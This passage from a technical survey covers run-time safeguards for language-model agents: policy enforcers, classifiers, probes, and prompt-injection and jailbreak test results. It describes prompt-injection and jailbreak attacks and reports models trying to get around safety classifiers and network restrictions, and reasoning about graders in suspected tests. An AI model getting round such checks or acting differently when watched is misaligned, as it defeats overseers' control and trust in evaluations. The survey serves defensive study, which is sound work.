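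Wang and colleagues wrote the coding agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The coding results are therefore better evidence that the language can express such rules than that a set of rules will catch unlisted risks.

### Rules about where data came from

Whether an email is safe to send can depend on what the agent read before writing it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise a vendor's document containing an instruction to send internal data to an outside address, an attack known as prompt injection.

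Their enforcer, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which every query on a finite set of facts is certain to finish. The main rule for this example is

$$\text{Deny}(a) \leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a),\ \text{Tainted}(a),\ \text{HasSecret}(a).$$

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrecy spreads in the same way. Suppose the agent reads the vendor's document and a confidential file, then proposes an email to an outsider. The email depends on both, so it is labelled both tainted and secret, and the enforcer blocks it. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the email would be tainted but not secret, and the enforcer would allow it.

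The links record possible influence, so everything the model writes counts as depending on its whole conversation so far. After reading both files, this agent could therefore not email an outsider about anything. Palumbo and colleagues measured how much such caution hinders an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, and in every row below it received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

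| Enforcement | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Only tools selected at the start | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| No consequential calls after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Origin checks on each action and its inputs | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The rules in the third row also restrict disclosure of confidential data. The rules in the last row check whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from, so they can permit a safe action even after the agent has read something untrusted. These rules gave nearly the same security as the stricter ones and allowed almost twice as many tasks. Only limiting the agent's tools let more tasks succeed but also let through over three times as many attacks.

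Enforcement can disrupt agents' work much less when they have a legitimate way to satisfy the rule. In a system of cooperating agents that look up drug labels, the agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, because a blocked agent could request approval and try again. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

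FORGE can guarantee compliance with its rules only if it intercepts every route to the outside world and records events correctly. A program that opened its own network connection, for example, could bypass it.

### Checking a whole plan before it starts

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, restores some of the foresight that a safe region would provide. Before calling any tool, the agent writes a plan with branches that depend on the results of earlier steps. A program then tries to prove that every call will meet its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

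An agent asked to cancel a reservation might plan to look it up, check when the customer booked it, and cancel it if that was within the last 24 hours. The proof that this plan follows the rules fails because the plan never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown. The agent receives the reason and repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. A run-time monitor still checks each call, because the proof may be incomplete and the agent may depart from the plan. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find the remaining permitted steps.

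Black-Box Simplex also checks plans in advance, but it can carry out a stored plan without the learned component, whereas Soteria normally lets the language model choose each call. Soteria also relies on written descriptions of what each tool requires and returns instead of a model of the world. But it can enforce some rules about later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a monitor that checks only the write cannot ensure.

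The table gives the percentage of τ²-bench tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline, no enforcer | Airline, AgentSpec | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no enforcer | Retail, AgentSpec | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 | 50 | 60 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 36 | 62 | 34.2 | 32.5 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 26 | 70 | 31.6 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
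| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 56 | 88 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 90.4 |

Soteria's agents broke no rules on any of the 207 tasks in the study. This is weaker evidence than the gains in completed tasks, because He and colleagues scored the agents against the rules that the monitor enforced and corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3.1 cents to 12.5 cents.

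A third benchmark used longer tasks with files and documents. Without an enforcer, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but it completed only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules.

Most of the reduction in violations came from the run-time monitor. With proved plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the monitor removed them all and raised success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. He and colleagues did not test their monitor without a plan, so the plan's contribution is less clear.

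### What an enforcer can guarantee in theory

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the limits of enforcers that must allow or block each call before it takes effect. Its example is an assistant whose three rules forbid emailing personal information to an unapproved recipient, paying one recipient more than a set amount per day, and sending anything after the user withdraws access.

The rules on payments and withdrawal are enforceable, because a program can keep a running total for each recipient and remember the withdrawal. Ray considers an enforcer that can read every condition reliably, and proves that it can enforce a rule without disturbing compliant agents only if the rule is a safety property and the enforcer can track whether a call would break it. The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" does not qualify. An enforcer that has to decide at once must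 either allow a payment that the agent may never confirm or block an agent that would have confirmed it. If the enforcer could hold a payment back, it might wait for the confirmation and then release both.

Designers would also like to detect rules that can never block anything, since these are probably mistakes. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go both up and down. A program can do it for a more limited rule language whose counters only go up, and that language is enough to express daily caps.

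The rule on personal information needs a learned judge, because no simple test can reliably recognise such information. The judge will miss some violations and block some harmless emails. The information available to the judge limits how good the trade-off between these two errors can be, and no extra software can improve on that limit.

Ray tried to set the thresholds of 23 judges so that each would be certified to miss at most 5% of violations, but every judge had to block everything to meet that limit. This result reflects the small sample as much as the judges, since each threshold was based on 17 or 18 examples of violations and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% limit.

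Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without an enforcer, but after a block one may stop and the other may attempt a new violation. Developers therefore cannot determine an enforcer's effect by running it over old logs. In 949 simulated attacks on a small agent, an enforcer with a learned judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the enforcer and 5 succeeded only with it.

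### Does enforcement help or hurt task success?

Reddy and colleagues found that an enforcer increased the task success of a gpt-4o-mini agent on the airline tasks, even though it took options away from the agent. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The researchers added four checks, written in ordinary code, that read the database before each change. A forbidden change usually spoils the task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get the task right.

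The checks raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of tasks, up from 8%. The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check blocked an action, though in one of these the agent was blocked repeatedly and never finished. The same checks raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

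Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested an enforcer that used a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to judge each change an agent proposed from a shortened record of the conversation. In the strictest setting, the agent had two chances to revise a rejected change before the enforcer blocked it. Over 2,160 episodes on airline and retail tasks, Im found no significant effect on how often agents made a change when the task called for none, or on how often they correctly made or withheld one.

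The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "verifier tax". In one study on τ-Bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. This evidence comes from a single study, and it does not show how much blocking reduced success, since agents may have completed few tasks safely without it.

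*Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a checker that combines code with a learned model that answers fixed questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a change. The checker lets the agent's third attempt through unchecked, so it guides the agent but does not guarantee that the agent follows the rules.

| Study | Agents | What checked the calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
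| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | Code with access to the database | Airline success 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Datalog rules | Airline success 74.7% → 81.5%, retail 86.3% → 87.4% |
| *Think Before You Act* | Six models on airline, eight on telecom | Code and a learned model | Success in all three attempts rose for four airline agents and fell for two; rose for all eight telecom agents |
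| Im | gpt-4.1, gpt-4.1-mini | Language model with a shortened record | No significant change on airline or retail |
| Study cited by Dantas and colleagues | Transactional agents | Blocking of unsafe actions | Under 5% of tasks safe and correct in most settings |

The choice of tasks explains part of the disagreement. Reddy and colleagues point out that the retail tools already refuse many forbidden calls, so an enforcer has little to add. With their retail checks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance. Im found that agents without an enforcer made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes but 0.8% of retail ones. He and colleagues' table shows the same pattern for AgentSpec, which improved results for three of four models on airline tasks and worsened them for all four on retail tasks, some slightly and some substantially.

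But Im and Reddy and colleagues both used the airline tasks, so the benchmark cannot be the whole explanation. Their checks also differed greatly in quality. An audit of 161 calls blocked by Reddy and colleagues' cancellation check, which accounted for most of their gain, found that every block was correct. Im's figures imply that gpt-4.1-mini made forbidden changes in 31 of 150 airline episodes without the enforcer and in 24 with the strictest version. The count for gpt-4.1 was 27 in both conditions. An enforcer with the right rule and facts would have stopped nearly all of these changes.

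Im's enforcer also blocked legitimate requests. It cut each message after 800 characters, and in one retail episode the order's status came at character 950. The judge rejected a valid change five times because it could not confirm the status, and the enforcer then ended the episode. Im did not fix the fault and rerun the test, so the result is evidence against this enforcer more than against checking tool calls in general.

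The verifier tax may depend on what an agent can do after a block. In many airline tasks the correct response is to refuse, so a blocked agent only has to explain why. If the task requires another permitted route, an agent told only that its action was blocked has to search for one, and it may try unsafe routes first. Soteria's plans address this problem. The telecom gains in *Think Before You Act* also fit this explanation, because the feedback in those tasks listed the troubleshooting steps an agent had skipped before giving up. No study in the table varied the feedback while keeping the rules the same, so this remains a hypothesis.

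### Errors in turning policy into rules

An enforcer reliably applies a rule even when the rule is wrong. Reddy and colleagues' baggage check was ordinary code, yet only 2 of the 42 calls it blocked were real violations. Such mistakes can be subtle. In an example from *Think Before You Act*, a language model turned a telecom rule about switching on roaming into a condition that was also met if the customer was not travelling. The rule then looked satisfied even when nobody had asked the customer about travel.

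Language models make many such errors. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the correct meaning. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for the household robot. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. For self-driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

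Human review helps. A language model drafted the formal rules for He and colleagues, who then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 rules, although they still found errors later. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every clause of the policy has a rule and that every rule has a clause to justify it.

Review cannot settle what an ambiguous policy means. Im and a colleague independently judged whether agents had complied with the written policy in 120 episodes, and they agreed on only 65%. After they settled on clearer criteria, agreement rose to 74%. Whoever writes a formal rule has to choose one reading of the policy, and customers or managers may have expected another.

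### RoboGuard

Some rules depend on surroundings that nobody can describe in advance. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that writes formal rules while the robot operates. It starts with general instructions, such as not harming people. A separate language model uses the robot's current map to turn these instructions into specific rules, such as not driving to a particular person's location. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against the rules and replaces the plan if it breaks them. Users cannot send messages to the rule-writing model, which makes it harder to manipulate.

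Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests to a robot, such as blocking an emergency exit, in three kinds of simulated environment. The robot's planner used GPT-4o, whose safety training led it to refuse nearly all of the requests when they were worded plainly. An automated jailbreak, which rewords a request to get past that training, produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3% and blocked none of the ten safe tasks. The attack succeeded in 2.5% of attempts when the attacker could test prompts against RoboGuard, and in 5.2% when the attacker had access to RoboGuard's internal state and the map.

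On a real wheeled robot, all 35 jailbreak attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and none did with it. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 35 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8% with RoboGuard.

The remaining failures came from the rule-writing step. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. When the model did not reason step by step, successful attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The map also has to be accurate, because RoboGuard cannot write a rule about a person the robot has not detected.

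A plan that passes can still go wrong while the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared several enforcers in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. A filter modelled on RoboGuard was as good at blocking unauthorised actions as the paper's own system, but it detected none of the violations that arose during execution. The paper's system, which kept monitoring the robot as it moved, detected 61.3% of them.

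## Combining safety training with run-time classifiers in language models

No exact rule separates a chemistry answer that would help someone make a weapon from a school lesson, so a program cannot look up the difference as it can look up whether a customer has already flown part of a trip. For dangers of this kind, developers of language models combine two learned safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads. They also add a classifier, a separately trained program that scores requests, answers or the model's internal activity while the model runs.

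The classifier serves as the monitor. It estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful, and the system intervenes when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Usually the system stops the answer, but it can also send the request to an older, less capable model, which acts as the backup controller.

Harmful requests are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 0.05% of the harmless ones. In ten million requests, it would block 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

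### Training the model

Safety training typically starts with a collection of harmful requests. People or other models rate replies, and training makes the preferred replies, such as refusals, more likely. Developers also include harmless requests that look harmful, so that the model does not refuse every question about poison.

Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to this collection. The objective resembles the one for controllers:

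$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L(\theta, a(x))\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a$ is a way of rewording it, and the loss $L$ is high when the model complies. Unlike a disturbance to a sensor reading, a rewording has no natural maximum size, and words do not change by small amounts. The search therefore relies heavily on attacks written by people and other language models, and it can miss whole families of attacks. Latent adversarial training avoids part of this problem by disturbing the network's internal activations, where a size limit makes sense.

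To train a model to resist prompt injection, developers can plant instructions in simulated web pages and emails, then reward the model for finishing the user's task without following them. Willison (2026) thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying any system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. In the case Willison discusses, 6,000 attempts had failed, but a more sophisticated attacker could still succeed.

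### Training and placing the classifier

The best-documented classifiers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted topics. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on every topic. Programs then translate, paraphrase and disguise these training examples, and a language model invents further attacks. To cover a new danger, developers can change the list and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

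The first design used two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it. The second could not wait for the end, because users see the text as it appears. It therefore learned to predict, after each token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer would turn out to be harmful. If $y$ is the correct label for the complete answer and $p_t$ is the estimate after token $t$, training minimises

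$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t),$$

plus a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. Towards the end of training, $p_t$ becomes the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system uses the classifier, since harmless text later in an answer cannot reverse a decision to stop it.

### What the first classifiers stopped

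Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model, and about 183 actively took part. They competed for prizes of up to $15,000 by trying to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a field. Such jailbreaks are the main concern because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

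The attackers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. One had seemed to, but only because a software fault in the rest of the enforcer let through up to 128 tokens after the monitor (the classifier) had correctly flagged the answer.

This prototype was too strict for commercial use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. They tested it with automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack absent from the classifiers' training. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19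 conversations. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. The cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attackers' prompts with different layers in place.

| Layers present | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

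The classifiers appear to provide nearly all the protection here, but the prompts came from people trying to get past a safety-trained model. Many of these prompts changed the meaning of the question so much that even the unguarded model rarely gave a harmful answer. With plainly worded requests, training would account for much more of the protection. In the RoboGuard tests, for example, GPT-4o's training led it to refuse nearly all such requests.

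### A cheaper successor

The original output classifier checked answers without seeing the requests, but some answers can be judged only in context. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier that checks the request and the answer together. This increased the compute required by half. To reduce it, they added a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra compute but does not itself cause a refusal.

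In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already computed. As the model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal values called activations, $\psi_t$. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.$$

A high $z_t$ indicates harm. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

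If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. A system that blocks anything above 0 would let the answer continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

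Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
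| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the first-generation system had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

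The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because breaches were so rare. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests. Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools.

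### The same model with and without safeguards

Attacking the same model with its run-time safeguards off and then on is the clearest way to separate the effect of training from that of the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does this for prompt injection in three settings. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, with an arrow from the result without safeguards to the result with them. All the models used extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting.

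| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03 → 2.09 | 7.14 → 5.11 | 31.5 → 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 2.25 → 1.46 | 0.93 → 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.82 → 0.46 | 29.7 → 0 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.25 | 3.70 → 0 |

The coding test had 40 scenarios and the computer-use test had 14, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Both used a set of probes as a safeguard, which check tool call results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and used a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

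Without run-time safeguards, attack success fell about 13-fold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in both coding and computer use. Turning on the probes for Opus 4.8 reduced it only 3.4-fold in coding and 1.4-fold in computer use. In the browser, auto mode had the larger effect, reducing successful attacks on Opus 4.8 about 400-fold, compared with 8.5-fold from switching to Opus 5 without safeguards.

Comparing the models only roughly measures the effect of safety training, because Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in many other ways. The automated attacker in the coding test had also practised on earlier models, which may have made the newer ones look more robust than they are.

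In the coding results, the probes missed roughly 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but about 90% of those against Mythos 5. The Mythos figure rests on about 36 successful attempts in eight scenarios, so it may be due to chance. If it is not, most attacks that worked on Mythos 5 also got past the probes, and a miss rate measured on one model would not reliably predict the rate for another.

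The zeros in the browser column also need careful interpretation. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would support an upper bound of about 0.23% on the success rate. However, the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario as one trial raises the bound to about 2.3%. Either bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) says that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that succeeded about 80% of the time.

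### Older tests and other developers

Earlier reports used different tests. The figures for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's account of its prompt-injection defences, which compares older safeguards with improved ones. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6. Its article *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives the figures for Opus 4.8 from the model's original system card of May 2026.

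| Model | Test | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | Browser, 100 attempts per environment | 13.8% | 10.7% older set, 2.0% improved set |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 7.6% older set, 1.4% improved set |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Run-time safeguards evidently vary widely in effectiveness. The older safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would have succeeded. The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards fell from 0.5% in May to 0.08% in July, while the rate without them stayed at 31.5%. Better safeguards probably explain the drop, which required no change to the model.

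Attack success rates from different tests should not be read as a trend. Without safeguards, the rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 13.8% in the older browser test, while VentureBeat reports 50.7% for its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in the later one, which was probably much harder. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface without safeguards, it was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200.

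The ranking of models depends on the test. Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks on Claude models without extra safeguards, using a 28-scenario benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan and other partners. Sonnet 5 had been more than 20 times as robust as Opus 4.8 in the coding test, but on this benchmark an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 5.9% of cases and against Opus 4.8 in 5.5%. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, 2.0%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, but Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards.

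Other developers also combine the two approaches. Microsoft, for example, uses a separate detector alongside techniques that help the model isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But published figures rarely separate the effects of the two. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a single robustness score, based on attacks OpenAI already knew about.

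Newer Claude figures are also harder to interpret. In the prompt injection tests reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a classifier can block a request and pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model. A low attack success rate could therefore reflect Fable's training, the classifier or Opus 4.8's response.

### Blind spots the two layers may share

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a simple, possibly perfect monitor does not apply here, since both layers are learned and both make mistakes. Developers therefore have to measure how often the layers fail together. There is reason to expect some overlap, because Anthropic builds its separate classifiers from Claude models, and a probe uses the activations of the model it guards. If the model mistakes a disguised request for a harmless one, its activations may look harmless too.

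Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence that the overlap is only partial. They trained a probe and two separate classifiers on the same kind of data and compared their scores on recorded jailbreak attempts. The better classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the other classifier's. Combining the better classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The two-stage design gives up part of this benefit to save money. In production, the probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so a harmful exchange that it scored as safe never got a second check.

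Anthropic describes the two parts of auto mode as failing independently, because the probes check data coming in and the classifier checks actions going out. Checking at different points should help, but the browser results include only the combined rate, and testing the claim would require results with each part on its own.

### Fallback, false alarms and patches

Anthropic found that Opus 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 scored slightly worse on some measures of behaviour than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves less well. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less able to do serious harm. This reasoning is sound for questions about weapons, but less so for a task that also contains a planted instruction, because Opus 4.8 was about 13 times as easy to fool as Opus 5 in the coding test.

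False alarms can also lead a model to try to get around its run-time enforcer. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Opus 5 and its earlier versions trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. The models were trying to finish the user's task, and in one case the classifier had wrongly blocked the work. This resembles the robot that kept "fighting" its shield, except that a language model can look for a way past the classifier itself.

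One advantage of a separate classifier is that developers can change it quickly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak led to US export controls on two Anthropic models, the company returned them to service with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only that technique. The following month, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, cutting the number of blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Work such as virology and toxicology remained blocked.

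The balance between training and classifiers also shifts from one release to the next, with more depending on the classifiers when a model refuses less on its own. In tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious agent requests less often than any other model compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic meanwhile gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin and accepted more false alarms until it could improve the classifiers.

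Some customers receive the model without some of these classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that anyone can use it. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, so vetting partly replaces the classifiers.

### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements are reliable only if a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model identifies half of the scenarios as likely tests and resists every attack in them, but 2% of attacks succeed in the rest. The measured attack success rate would be 1%, but the rate in ordinary use would be 2% if the model never mistook ordinary use for a test. The figures measured without safeguards are the most vulnerable to this error, because they depend entirely on the model's behaviour.

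Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. However, when Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found cases where the model appeared to be considering how a grader would judge it without saying so. One occurred outside training, when the model broke an explicit rule about how to fetch web pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its assessment the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.
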